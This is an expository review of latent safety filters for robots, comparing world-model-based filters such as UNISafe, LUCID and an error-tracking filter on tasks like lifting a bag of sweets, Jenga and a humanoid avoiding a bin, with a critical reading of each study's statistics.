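In the first experiment, a simulated car drives at a constant 1 metre per second and can only steer left, steer right or go straight. It must avoid a round obstacle with a half-metre radius. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 2,000 drives with random steering, using overhead images and the car's heading. For comparison, they trained a second filter that received the car's exact position and the true equations of motion.

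The image-based monitor had an F1 score of 0.984, against 0.987 for the monitor with full information. F1 combines the share of "safe" verdicts that are right with the share of safe states that the monitor recognises. A perfect score is 1, but F1 does not show which kind of error is more common. The image-based monitor labelled unsafe states as safe less often (0.3% of all states against 1.1%) but raised more false alarms (2.1% against 0.8%), so it was arguably better for safety.

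The researchers also tested the safety policies from 250 starting positions where an exact controller could always avoid the obstacle. The image-based policy kept the car safe in 240 cases, and the policy with full information did so in 246. A filter can therefore fail even when it detects danger in time, because its safety policy may not avoid the obstacle.

The second experiment used the three-block task, in which the arm may touch and tilt the outer blocks but must not knock them over. Nakamura and colleagues ran the trained task policy 50 times under each of four conditions: no filter, their own filter, and two settings of a filter called SQRL. SQRL uses the same world model and failure classifier as their filter but estimates the risk of a future violation instead of the worst margin.

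| Filter | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

With the latent safety filter, the number of runs with violations fell from 18 to 10 out of 50. If the filter made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 12% of the time in two independent sets of 50 runs, so this result alone is weak evidence of a safety gain. The filter had only one fewer violation than the stricter SQRL setting, but it let the arm complete its task much more often.

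### Fifteen lifts of a bag of sweets

For the real arm, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 trajectories: 1,000 with random movements, 150 in which a person picked up the bag without spilling the sweets, and 150 in which the sweets fell out. They first tested the filter while a person steered the arm. When the person gripped the closed end and pulled up sharply, the filter took over and the sweets stayed in the bag. When the person swung the bag from side to side, the filter only slowed the movement, and it did nothing when the person lifted the bag by its open end.

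They then tested the filter on two trained policies. The weak policy had learned from 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed so nothing could fall out. The strong policy had learned from 100 careful lifts. Each policy made 15 lifts with the filter and 15 without. Attempts in which the gripper missed the bag did not count.

Without the filter, the weak policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15, a reduction of 63.6%. Three of those four spills lost a single sweet each, and the fourth lost 24% of the bag. The strong policy spilled one sweet in one lift both with and without the filter.

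The filter probably helped the weak policy, since a gap this large would appear only about 3% of the time if the filter made no difference. But 15 lifts are far too few to establish how safe the filtered arm is. The 95% confidence interval for its spill rate runs from about 8% to 55%. Even if none of the 15 lifts had spilled, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 18%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 lifts in a row without a spill. Real-robot trials rarely include that many lifts, because someone has to put the bag back after each one.

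The trial also measured spills without reporting how often the weak policy finished the job safely.

In the last test, the arm replayed a recorded pull known to cause a spill. The filter prevented the spill with Skittles bags in other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, which come in stiffer, more papery bags. With one of them, the filter intervened before the spill but could not prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the new bags as bags, but the transition model had never learned how stiff ones move. The foil bag in the conformal prediction example posed the same problem, and later filters are designed to detect such unfamiliar cases.

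### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* addresses the problem of the arm that spills nothing because it lifts nothing. A switching filter replaces a bad action with the one that leads furthest from danger, which may also lead away from the task. The alternative is to look for the action closest to the proposed one that still satisfies

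$$V(s') \;\ge\; \alpha\, V(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The value may then fall only gradually. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the cart with four squares left at speed 2 has a value of 3, so the next value must be at least 1.5. Keeping its speed would lead to a value of 1, so the filter slows the cart by one, a step earlier than the switching filter would have.

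The original latent safety value was not suited to this rule. The classifier's output jumps from clearly safe to clearly failed when the spill happens, so the value stays high for nearly all actions until it is almost too late, and the filter cannot distinguish a slightly riskier pull from a slightly gentler one. The network that estimates the value had also been trained mostly on the safety policy's cautious movements, with few examples of the lifting actions it would later have to evaluate.

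The researchers trained a smoother classifier from the same yes-or-no labels and added the task policy's actions to the practice data. The real arm lifted the bag without spilling in 80% of attempts with the new filter, up from 38% with the switching filter. In one example, the new filter steered the gripper towards a safer part of the bag, and the task policy then completed the lift.

### Letting the user choose what to avoid

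If a robot has a filter that prevents spills and its owner also wants it to keep crumbs away from a laptop, someone has to label new images and train a new filter. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user show the robot a photograph of the unwanted outcome instead.

The world model encodes the photograph, and a small additional network measures how similar the current situation is to it. This similarity measure replaces the failure classifier, and conformal prediction sets how similar a situation must be to count as a failure. During training, the algorithm treats randomly chosen recorded images as outcomes to avoid, so the filter can later accept a new photograph without retraining.

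In a simulated car task, the additional network reduced the share of unsafe states that the filter classified as safe from 48% to 8.2%. (These are the published false-positive rates, which are consistent with the other published rates only if "positive" means safe.) A filter made for one fixed obstacle classified 4.1% of unsafe states as safe. Agrawal and colleagues describe the two filters as comparable, but the adaptable one made this dangerous error twice as often. Its adaptability is probably not the cause, because a fixed filter that used similarity instead of a classifier had an error rate of 8.0%.

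The calibration let the user adjust how far the car stayed from obstacles. When Agrawal and colleagues calibrated the filter for obstacle radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres. However, the conformal guarantee covers only the similarity measure. The researchers apply the same threshold to the learned safety value and assume that its errors are small.

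A real Franka arm had to sweep chocolates across a table without pushing them into a forbidden region shown in a photograph. The researchers replayed 30 recorded sweeps that came close to such a region. With AnySafe, the chocolates were too close to it in fewer than 2% of the recorded states. Three fixed filters, each trained separately for one region, did worse, and none of them detected a forbidden region that lay between two of theirs.

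The method assumes that the photograph resembles something in the world model's training data. The similarity network also needed labels for the position of the chocolates in 300 trajectories, which take more work than marking the moment of a spill. It treats scenes as similar when their objects are in similar places, which is a narrow definition of harm.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a filter that takes camera images and a written constraint, such as an object to avoid. A written constraint can describe more kinds of harm than a photograph can. The filter computes its safety value from a VLA's features instead of a world model's latent state. In simulated pick-and-place, table-wiping and block-stacking tasks, it reduced violations and worked partly for constraints it had not seen in training, but only those from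 the same families as the training constraints. The researchers also found that telling a VLA what to avoid can have little effect on its actions, which is a good reason to keep the filter separate.

### A humanoid and a blue bin

Two-legged robots are among the hardest to stop safely. In the master's thesis *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Washington University in St. Louis), Li (2026) tested reachability filters on a Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.32 metres tall that weighs 35 kg. Rather than controlling the joints, the filter changes three commands (forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate) that the robot's own walking controller carries out. The robot counts as unsafe when it is within a metre of an obstacle.

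Li compared filters that used a camera, a distance-measuring laser scanner (LiDAR), or both. Each filter had two versions. The plain version used a learned safety value to evaluate the proposed command directly. In the other, a world model first predicted the next latent state, and the filter evaluated that prediction. This design isolates what the world model contributes, which the bag trial did not do.

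The real tests used ten arrangements of start, goal and a blue bin placed so that the unfiltered robot would walk into it. Li trained the filters in simulation and then adjusted them with 157 recorded walks of the real robot. After that adjustment, the results out of ten runs were:

| Sensors | Reached goal, plain | Collided, plain | Reached goal, world model | Collided, world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
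| Camera | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| LiDAR | 7 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Both | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

In the remaining runs, the robot neither collided nor reached the goal. The choice of sensors affected the results far more than the world model, which made almost no difference. With the camera alone, the difference from the world model was one run in ten, which could easily be chance. The simulation results were also mixed. With both sensors, the world model raised the success rate from 79% to 82% but also raised the collision rate from 18% to 19%. With LiDAR alone, it made both rates slightly worse.

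The best of these filters collided once in ten runs, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 45%, so even it is far from fit for use around people. Recorded data from the real robot helped more than the world model did. Before the adjustment, the plain camera filter collided in eight of ten runs.

World models may still be useful to filters when no sensor directly measures the danger, such as how close a bag is to spilling. They have less to contribute when avoiding a bin, because LiDAR measures the distance directly and a prediction one step ahead adds little. This argument is plausible but untested, since nobody has run the bag trial without the world model's forecast.

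### Choosing the vision encoder

Whether a forecast helps at all can depend on the encoder that turns images into latent states. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared five encoders pretrained on large collections of images or video. They tested each filter for 50 episodes in simulated tasks and measured the average number of time steps per episode that the robot spent in a failure state.

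One task had a humanoid put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand. Without a filter, the count was 4.98. With an encoder called R3M, the count fell to 1.88 when the filter applied the safety value directly to the action, but rose to 8.14, worse than with no filter, when a world model predicted the next state first. With patch features from the encoder DINOv2, the type of features used for the bag, prediction helped, and the count was 1.86 with it and 3.52 without it. The world model built on R3M produced visibly poorer predicted images, which may explain the difference.

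The safest filters overall used DINOv2's single summary vector for each image and continued training the encoder together with the safety value. This reduced the count in the apple task to 0.42. However, training the encoder further makes an existing world model unusable, because the latent states no longer mean what they meant when the world model learned to predict them. Retraining took one to two days for each task and encoder. In a driving task, the same approach halved the violations, but the car reached its goal in only 26% of episodes, compared with 100% without a filter.

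Tabbara and colleagues also found that a good failure classifier does not guarantee a good filter. An encoder may clearly show that the hand is touching the bowl but still be a poor basis for learning which movements lead to that contact.

### Hazards missing from the latent state

A filter can't react to something the latent state leaves out, sometimes because the sensor never captured it. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate, with a filter meant to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With a colour camera and a thermal camera, the filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. With the colour camera alone, it failed in 85% of trials.

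In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. A colour image can show a spill after it happens, but not whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the world model that used only colour images predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor in the gripper, which can detect the bottle's contents, the model made this error once.

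Ordinary accuracy figures can hide this kind of gap. A simple classifier predicted from a colour image whether the wax was too hot with 87% accuracy, but most images showed wax at a safe temperature. Kim and colleagues estimate that a colour image removed only 22% of the uncertainty about overheating, compared with 80% for a thermal image. One of their remedies is to train the world model with thermal images even if the robot will later have only a colour camera. Their remedies made the arm safer and more cautious.

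In other cases the camera captures the hazard but the encoder discards it. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a planner pushing a ball through a maze with one movable block. The block's position was available only from the camera images. They created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in that position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The world model's latent state contained almost no trace of the block, and the filter that used it made the same decision in both scenes of every pair.

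A filter that can't tell some dangerous pushes from safe ones has to refuse many safe pushes to block the dangerous ones. Mootz and colleagues compared three filter designs. They used conformal prediction to set each design's threshold so that it would let through about 2% of dangerous actions. In the first design, a classifier reads the world model's ordinary latent state. In the second, the world model also learns to predict the safety labels. In the third, a separate encoder learns from the safety labels alone, and the world model is unchanged.

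| Filter reads | Safe actions refused | Block collisions let through | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model's latent state | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Latent state trained with safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision with a wall or the block. The filter with the separate encoder reduced this to 7%. The other two filters reduced it to 4% and 1%, mainly because they stopped the ball before it made much progress.

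All three filters met the 2% target for dangerous actions overall, but the first let through 15% of the actions in which the block was the danger. Its overall rate stayed low because walls caused most of the hazards and it handled walls well. A developer who checked only that rate would not have noticed that the filter handled the block poorly.

A related theoretical paper, *Latent Safety Filters* (2026), shows that a filter can rate an unsafe state as safe without any detectable prediction error. This can happen when the encoder drops a feature and the world model predicts the remaining ones perfectly. If the missing feature fades by itself, a wider safety margin is enough. If it can grow without limit and affects safety, no adjustment after the encoder can repair the filter.

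These results suggest that the filter should have its own encoder, at least when the planner's world model was trained without regard to safety. They come from one simulated maze with 64-by-64-pixel images, so the experiment needs to be repeated on a real arm.

### Picking a plan or calling a person

A filter of this kind evaluates one action at a time, but a robot can also compare several complete plans before acting. In *From Foresight to Forethought* (2025), a policy proposes candidate plans, a world model predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, chooses the best. For the bag, the vision-language model might compare a hard pull on the closed end with a slow lift from the middle, without anyone having to train a spill classifier first.

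Very short predictions often don't help, because after half a second the bag looks much the same in every imagined outcome. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) lengthens the predictions by alternating between the policy and the world model. The policy proposes a few movements, the world model predicts the resulting images, and the cycle repeats with the policy continuing from those images. The vision-language model then describes each imagined outcome in words before choosing among them.

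*Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) adds the option of requesting human help when no plan is acceptable. Its vision-language model checks four frames from each imagined outcome and rejects plans that would hit an object. This is a sensible use of a forecast, since stopping to request help rarely causes damage. But four frames can miss a brief collision, and the check covers only what the world model predicted. Comparing many plans also favours plans with overly optimistic forecasts.

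Other systems raise an alarm during the task instead of choosing between plans. *Foresight* (2026) monitors a world model's predicted latent states during long tasks and learns only from whether each recorded attempt succeeded. It has a conformal guarantee, as does the method of Mootz and colleagues, but the two guarantees limit different errors. *Foresight* sets its threshold using successful attempts, which limits false alarms but not missed failures. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on dangerous actions, which limits missed failures.

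*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a monitor whose world model was trained only on normal work by two-armed robots handling cables in data centres. The monitor raises an alarm when the model becomes unusually uncertain or when what happens differs too much from its forecast. Because training requires no examples of failure, the method suits failures that nobody has anticipated. However, some differences from the forecast may be harmless, and the monitor can detect a difference only after it occurs, which may be too late to prevent a failure.

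### Spills, labels and delay

Like a cost head, a filter needs examples of harm in its training data. SafeDojo took its examples of collisions from a simulator, while Nakamura and colleagues spilled real sweets 150 times. Collecting real failures this way is practical only when the harm is that mild.

Labelling the 1,300 trajectories took the lead researcher only about two and a half hours. Sweets that had left the bag stayed out, so the researcher only had to mark the first frame in which they were out and count every frame from then on as a failure. If the failure were a robot brushing against someone's arm, people would have to label the start and end of each contact, and they might disagree about which contacts count.

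These filters run fast enough for slow robots. The slowest one that Tabbara and colleagues measured took 19 milliseconds per decision, including the forecast, and the bag filter had 67 milliseconds available for each decision. Li's humanoid had to send its data to an external computer with a desktop graphics card, so its filter also depended on that connection.

Smoothing can add more delay than computation. Li's camera filter averages features from the last ten frames, which at 15 frames per second are 0.3 seconds old on average. The robot walks at about a quarter of a metre per second, so it moves about 8 centimetres in that time. This hardly matters for a stationary bin, but a person who steps into the robot's path would show up in the average only gradually.

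## Robot trials of filters that allow for the model's own errors

The filter for the bag of sweets failed on stiff M&M's bags, probably because its world model had never learned how they move. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows a similar failure in a simpler setting. A simulated car has to avoid two regions, but its world model was trained on recordings that include no drive into one of them. When the model predicts such a drive, the imagined car enters the region and then reappears at a safe position outside it, so a filter that relies on this prediction classifies the drive as safe.

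Researchers have since tried three kinds of filter that allow for the model's errors. One detects actions for which several models' predictions differ. Another compares each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later, and a third assumes the worst outcome that is plausible under its world model.

### Counting unfamiliar situations as failures

Seo and colleagues call their filter UNISafe. It adds an ensemble to the basic latent safety filter: in the robot tasks, five small networks that learn from the same recordings but start from different random weights. Each takes the current latent state and an action, and predicts a probability distribution $p_k$ over the next latent state. The filter then computes

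$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

where $K$ is the number of networks and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the spread of all the predictions pooled together, and the second is the average spread of a single prediction. If all five networks predict that the sweets could tumble anywhere within the same 5 cm, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero, because the networks have learned that the outcome is a matter of chance. If each predicts a different, narrow range, the pooled spread is much larger. For five equally wide predictions that do not overlap at all, $u$ is log 5, or about 1.6. This score therefore measures epistemic uncertainty separately from chance.

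The score has to cover the action as well as the predicted state. The imagined car reappears in an ordinary place outside the region, so only its jump there is unusual. In a driving test whose training data contained no failures, the filter classified 44% of unsafe states as safe when its detector scored only predicted states. This fell to 12% with a similar detector that also scored the action, and to 5% with UNISafe's ensemble.

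The researchers set the limit on $u$ using conformal prediction on recordings they kept out of training. They had 30 such recordings of a real arm playing Jenga. For each one, they found the value of $u$ that 90% of the steps stayed below, then took the 28th smallest of these 30 values as the limit, $u_{\max}$. There is then at least a 90% probability that 90% of the steps in a new recording from the same source will be within the limit. This guarantee restricts false alarms in familiar situations, but it doesn't cover how many unfamiliar situations the filter will catch, since nobody has a representative sample of those.

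UNISafe then changes the margin function, which is negative in the failure set, to

$$\tilde{\ell} = \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \kappa\,(u_{\max} - u)\big\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Suppose the failure classifier gives a comfortable margin of 0.8, but $u$ is 0.7 and the limit is 0.5. With $\kappa = 1$, the new margin is −0.2, so the step counts as a failure even though the classifier found nothing wrong.

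Reachability analysis uses this new margin, so the unsafe set also includes states from which the robot can no longer avoid unfamiliar situations. The safety policy learns to turn back while the situation is still familiar. In an extended version, the robot stops and asks for help if even the safety policy's action has too high a score. With this rule, the Jenga arm kept working when the target block had a new colour, but stopped when the scene looked very different from the training images.

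### From toy blocks to a Jenga tower

The main simulated test was a version of the three-block task, in which an arm must pull the middle block out of a stack without letting the top one fall. Seo and colleagues ran a trained task policy from 1,000 starting positions with each filter.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
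| Basic latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with plain variance as its score | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the basic filter but overrode about five times as many actions. Plain variance does not separate the model's lack of knowledge from randomness in the outcome. When the filter used it as the uncertainty score, there were slightly fewer failures, but more than a quarter of attempts went unfinished.

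The filter also did better than an uncertainty penalty applied during training. A policy trained on recordings with such a penalty failed in 63% of attempts, and adding UNISafe at run time reduced this to 26%. But most of the prevented failures became unfinished attempts, and safe successes rose only from 36% to 41%.

For the real Jenga tests, Seo and colleagues trained on 720 recordings, 90 of which showed a failure. They then replayed 50 recorded movement sequences that had toppled the tower. With the basic filter, 82% of the replays still ended in failure. With UNISafe, 8% did (95% confidence interval about 2% to 19%). The difference is too large to be due to chance. But the blocks always started in the same arrangement, and replaying only failed pulls doesn't test whether the filter would let the arm finish a safe one.

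In another driving test, the researchers started with 1,000 careful drives and added different numbers of random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. With no random drives, the basic filter did no better than guessing at telling safe states from unsafe ones, while UNISafe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe states and on unsafe states) of 84%. With 500 random drives, both reached 97%. UNISafe is therefore most useful where developers cannot collect examples of failure, which is often the case near people.

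### When all the predictions are wrong in the same way

Disagreement within an ensemble cannot reveal a mistake that all its networks share. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car that moves 1.5 times as fast as it did in training once it enters a slippery zone. Every network still predicts the old speed, so the disagreement score hardly changes when the car enters the zone, and it stays below the limit until the car hits an obstacle.

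Long imagined rollouts can hide errors in another way. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied a widely used type of latent world model, which UNISafe also uses, on four simulated control tasks. They found that ensemble disagreement measures uncertainty about the next step well, but measures the error that builds up over many steps poorly. Rollouts that began in unfamiliar states tended to drift towards familiar ones, so disagreement fell even though the predictions had moved away from what would really happen. They describe their visual evidence for this drift as an observation, not a definitive finding.

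UNISafe has some protection because its safety value depends on the lowest margin in the rollout, so one flagged step is enough to make it negative. But if the ensemble fails to flag the step where the rollout goes wrong, the later steps may look normal.

### Checking predictions against what happened

A robot can detect a shared mistake by looking at the result of its last action. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) tested an early filter of this kind, ACoFi, in two simulated driving tasks. After each new observation, ACoFi checks the safety value it gave the previous action and becomes more cautious if that value was too high. It had fewer safety violations than a filter with a fixed threshold. However, the same learned safety network produces both the original value and the corrected one. On Cao and Bansal's slippery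 road, that network was wrong in the same direction both times, so ACoFi's error score stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up.

Cao and Bansal instead measure the world model's error directly. At each step, the world model predicts a latent state $\hat{z}_t$, and the encoder then computes $z_t$ from the new camera images. The distance between them is the prediction error $e_t$. The filter assumes that the next prediction could be wrong by up to a radius $q$, and it adjusts this radius by adaptive conformal inference:

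$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - m_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of errors that may exceed the radius, $\alpha_t$ is a working value that changes at every step, and $\eta$ is the step size. The miss indicator $m_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. To set the new radius, the software sorts the $t$ errors so far from smallest to largest and takes the one at position $\lceil (t+1)(1-\alpha_{t+1}) \rceil$. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, so the software takes a larger error and the radius widens.

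The filter then searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds. A cap on the radius, calibrated on earlier recordings, keeps the search from reaching states that make no physical sense. At the start of a run, when few errors have been recorded, the filter sets the radius to the cap.

Suppose the arm with the bag of sweets has logged 19 errors of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.9, and $\alpha_t$ is at its target of 0.2. The radius is the 16th smallest error, 1.6. Cao and Bansal use a step size of 0.05, so a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and a hit raises it by 0.01. Suppose also that each proposed movement has a predicted safety value of 0.6, that the lowest value within the radius is 0.2 lower for each unit of radius, and that the filter overrides anything at or below 0.2. If the bag now starts to swing unexpectedly, three updates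 could go as follows:

| New error | Miss? | $\alpha_t$ after update | New radius | Lowest safety value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.28 | Allow |
| 3.0 | Yes | 0.16 | 1.8 | 0.24 | Allow |
| 3.2 | Yes | 0.12 | 3.0 | 0.00 | Override |
| 1.0 | No | 0.13 | 3.0 | 0.00 | Override |

The first large error barely changes the radius, and the filter intervenes only after the second. At 15 decisions a second the delay is short, but a spill can also happen quickly. After the third update the radius stays at 3.0, and one more accurate prediction would bring it back to 1.9.

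Adaptive conformal inference guarantees that, even if conditions change, the share of misses over $T$ steps differs from the target by at most $17/T$ with these settings. The cap on the radius weakens this guarantee. For a ten-second run with the settings from the real-robot trial, at most 56% of the errors exceed the radius, with a probability of at least 75%. The weaker guarantee also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration recordings. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter's own interventions can break this assumption and that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety, so the evidence for the filter comes from the trials.

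### A vase and a tomato

In simulation, Cao and Bansal had an arm put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, their filter had the fewest failures of those tested and a similar success rate. When they fed the world model delayed images or changed the length of its time steps, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the basic filter or ACoFi. UNISafe had even fewer failures, but often left the task unfinished. It kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar, so its safety policy kept taking over and the arm stalled. The filters shared an intervention threshold of 0.15, which may have contributed, since Seo and colleagues had used 0.1 and 0.05 in their own manipulation tests.

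Cao and Bansal's filter lets the arm enter unfamiliar situations and pulls it back only when predictions go wrong. This filter also left more attempts unfinished after the changes, partly because the task policy had never learned to resume after an interruption.

In the real-robot trial, a Franka arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and a miss counted as a failure. The researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws in each of three conditions with each of four filters, 480 runs in all. In the normal condition, every filter prevented a significant number of failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the basic filter and ACoFi were largely ineffective, while UNISafe and the new filter both prevented many failures. When the images reached the world model ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) late, the best of the other filters prevented only half as many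 failures as the new one. Each late image looked normal, so the predictions of UNISafe's ensemble were unlikely to disagree.

The results are encouraging, but 20 failed throws per condition is a small sample. Replays also would not show the problem that UNISafe had with the vase, because the arm follows a recorded sequence of actions whatever the filter does and so cannot get stuck in a loop of proposed and overridden actions. Searching for the lowest safety value more than doubles the computing time, from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, but this still fits within the 67 milliseconds available.

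### A simulated opponent

The basic filter averages over the possible outcomes, so it may let an action pass even when the world model predicts a small chance of disaster. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, give the example of a robot arm that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may serve the egg properly or flip it over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula, which the cameras cannot see.

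Their method, LUCID, trains the safety value against an opponent, a second network that alters the world model's predictions to make the outcome as bad as possible:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{F}(z,a)} \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim p}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

The safety policy picks the action $a$, and the opponent then picks the distribution $p$ of the next state from a permitted set $\mathcal{F}$. This set contains only distributions that stay close to the model's original prediction and lead to states resembling those in the training data. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this closeness and accounts for how much variation the model predicts. Conformal prediction sets the limits for both conditions from held-out recordings.

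Seo and Bajcsy tested these limits on a simulated car whose steering randomly reverses. An opponent can turn any swerve into a swerve the other way, so the safest choice is often to drive straight. A basic filter classified 13% of unsafe states as safe, and LUCID reduced this to 4.6%. Without the requirement that states look familiar, the opponent produced impossible crashes, and the filter classified 38% of safe states as unsafe. When the researchers replaced the divergence with ordinary distance in latent space, that figure rose to 79%. Cao and Bansal's filter also searches within an ordinary distance, but its radius is adaptive and capped, so this result may not apply to it.

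In a larger simulation, a robot arm tilted one block so that another slid off it onto a third. The sliding block's weight, friction and bounciness varied between runs, and the robot was not given their values. Each row below comes from 2,000 runs of the same task policy.

| Filter | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% |
| Average over predicted outcomes | 45% | 54% |
| Worst of several sampled outcomes | 46% | 50% |
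| Opponent without the familiarity limit | 0% | 43% |
| LUCID | 73% | 19% |

Sampling a few outcomes and preparing for the worst of them helped little, probably because a small sample tends to miss the rare worst outcomes. LUCID also helped when the physics was the same in every run, because the cameras still could not show the blocks' exact positions. Failures fell from 39% with the averaging filter to 18% with LUCID.

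In a further test, the researchers replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 different physical settings. LUCID reduced the failure rate from 47% to 11%, but the success rate rose only from 33% to 34%. Nearly all the prevented failures became unfinished attempts, whose share rose from 20% to 55%.

For the real egg, the researchers replayed 50 recorded movements on a bare spatula and on two kinds of tape, and LUCID reduced failures from 44% to 13%. They also used the opponent to choose between plans. A VLA proposed eight sequences of 16 actions each, and the software picked the one with the best result under the opponent's predictions. The success rate over 20 trials rose from 35% to 70%. A gap this large would appear about 6% of the time if the method made no difference, so the result is promising but needs more trials.

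### Choosing between the three

Nobody has tested all three filters on the same task. Seo and Bajcsy compared LUCID with simpler ways of handling uncertain outcomes, but not with Cao and Bansal's error-tracking filter. LUCID uses UNISafe's ensemble score during training, so the two methods can work together.

| | UNISafe | Error-tracking filter | LUCID |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it detects | Actions on which the ensemble's predictions differ | Predictions that have just proved wrong | Bad outcomes that the model treats as plausible |
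| When it can react | Before the action | After one or more errors | Before the action |
| Observed cost | Stalls in unfamiliar situations | More unfinished attempts after changes; twice the computing time | More unfinished attempts when physics varies |
| What it misses | Mistakes the whole ensemble shares | Harm that comes with the first error | Outcomes the model never learned |

For a robot in a home kitchen, UNISafe seems sensible where mistakes could have serious consequences and the robot can stop safely. The error-tracking filter suits gradual changes such as a worn gripper or a delayed camera, because small errors appear well before any harm. LUCID is useful for hidden variation that the developers have recorded, such as different amounts of oil. It needs a world model that predicts a probability distribution, so it would not work directly with the bag filter's model, which predicts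 a single next state.

Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished attempt is less serious than a failure because the robot can try again. This is true of the vase, but if an arm stalls with a pan of wax on a hotplate, the wax overheats.

In their simulated maze, Mootz and colleagues tightened the limit on dangerous pushes from 2% to 0.2%, and the share of safe pushes refused rose from 30% to 67%. With the separate safety encoder, it rose only from 16% to 28%.

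They also prove a lower limit on refusals for a filter that sorts similar situations and actions into groups and makes one decision for each group. If a group of 50 pushes contains one dangerous push, the filter has to refuse all 50 to stop it. With 100 groups of latent states, each divided further by type of push, about 96% of safe pushes shared a group with a dangerous one when the filter used the world model's latent state, compared with about 45% when it used the separate encoder. A trained classifier can distinguish between pushes within a group.

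### Errors that escape all three

In the maze, where the latent state left out the movable block, the filter approved the same push in both scenes in 116 of the 600 pairs, although the push hit the block in one of the two scenes. None of the three remedies would fix this. The ensemble receives the same input in both scenes, and the opponent can't use a block that the latent state leaves out. The error-tracking filter compares the prediction with a new latent state from the same encoder, which leaves out the block again, so the two can match perfectly while the ball heads for a collision.

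All three also depend on a failure classifier, so none of them would flag a harm that nobody labelled, such as a toddler choking on a sweet.

These filters can fail when there is a hidden fault, even if the encoder and the labels are good. For example, a bag with a weak seam may look like any other bag. If the seams held in every recording, all five networks predict that the sweets will stay inside, and the opponent has no plausible prediction in which they fall out of the bottom. The first prediction error then occurs when the sweets spill.

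## Testing policies in a world model and checking the results on real robots

All three filters act only once the robot is in use. Before then, developers can use model-based evaluation to estimate how often a policy will fail. They run the finished policy many times in a world model and count the failures. Several groups have compared such estimates with trials on real robots. The world models usually rank policies correctly, but their estimates of how often each policy fails are often wrong, and a decision to release a robot depends on that rate.

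Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Ctrl-World*, describe a typical procedure:

1. The developer photographs a real scene with every camera the policy uses and gives the policy an instruction.
2. The policy proposes a short sequence of actions. In Ctrl-World this is 15 actions, or about one second of movement.
3. The world model takes the images, a few earlier frames and the proposed actions, and generates the video that the cameras would have recorded.
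4. The policy receives the last generated frames as if they were real and proposes its next actions. Twenty such cycles make an attempt of about 20 seconds.
5. A person or a vision-language model looks at the video and marks the attempt as a success or a failure.

*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) points out that the same policy can act differently in two world models, because the policy reacts to the images they generate. An early error in the video can therefore change everything the policy does afterwards.

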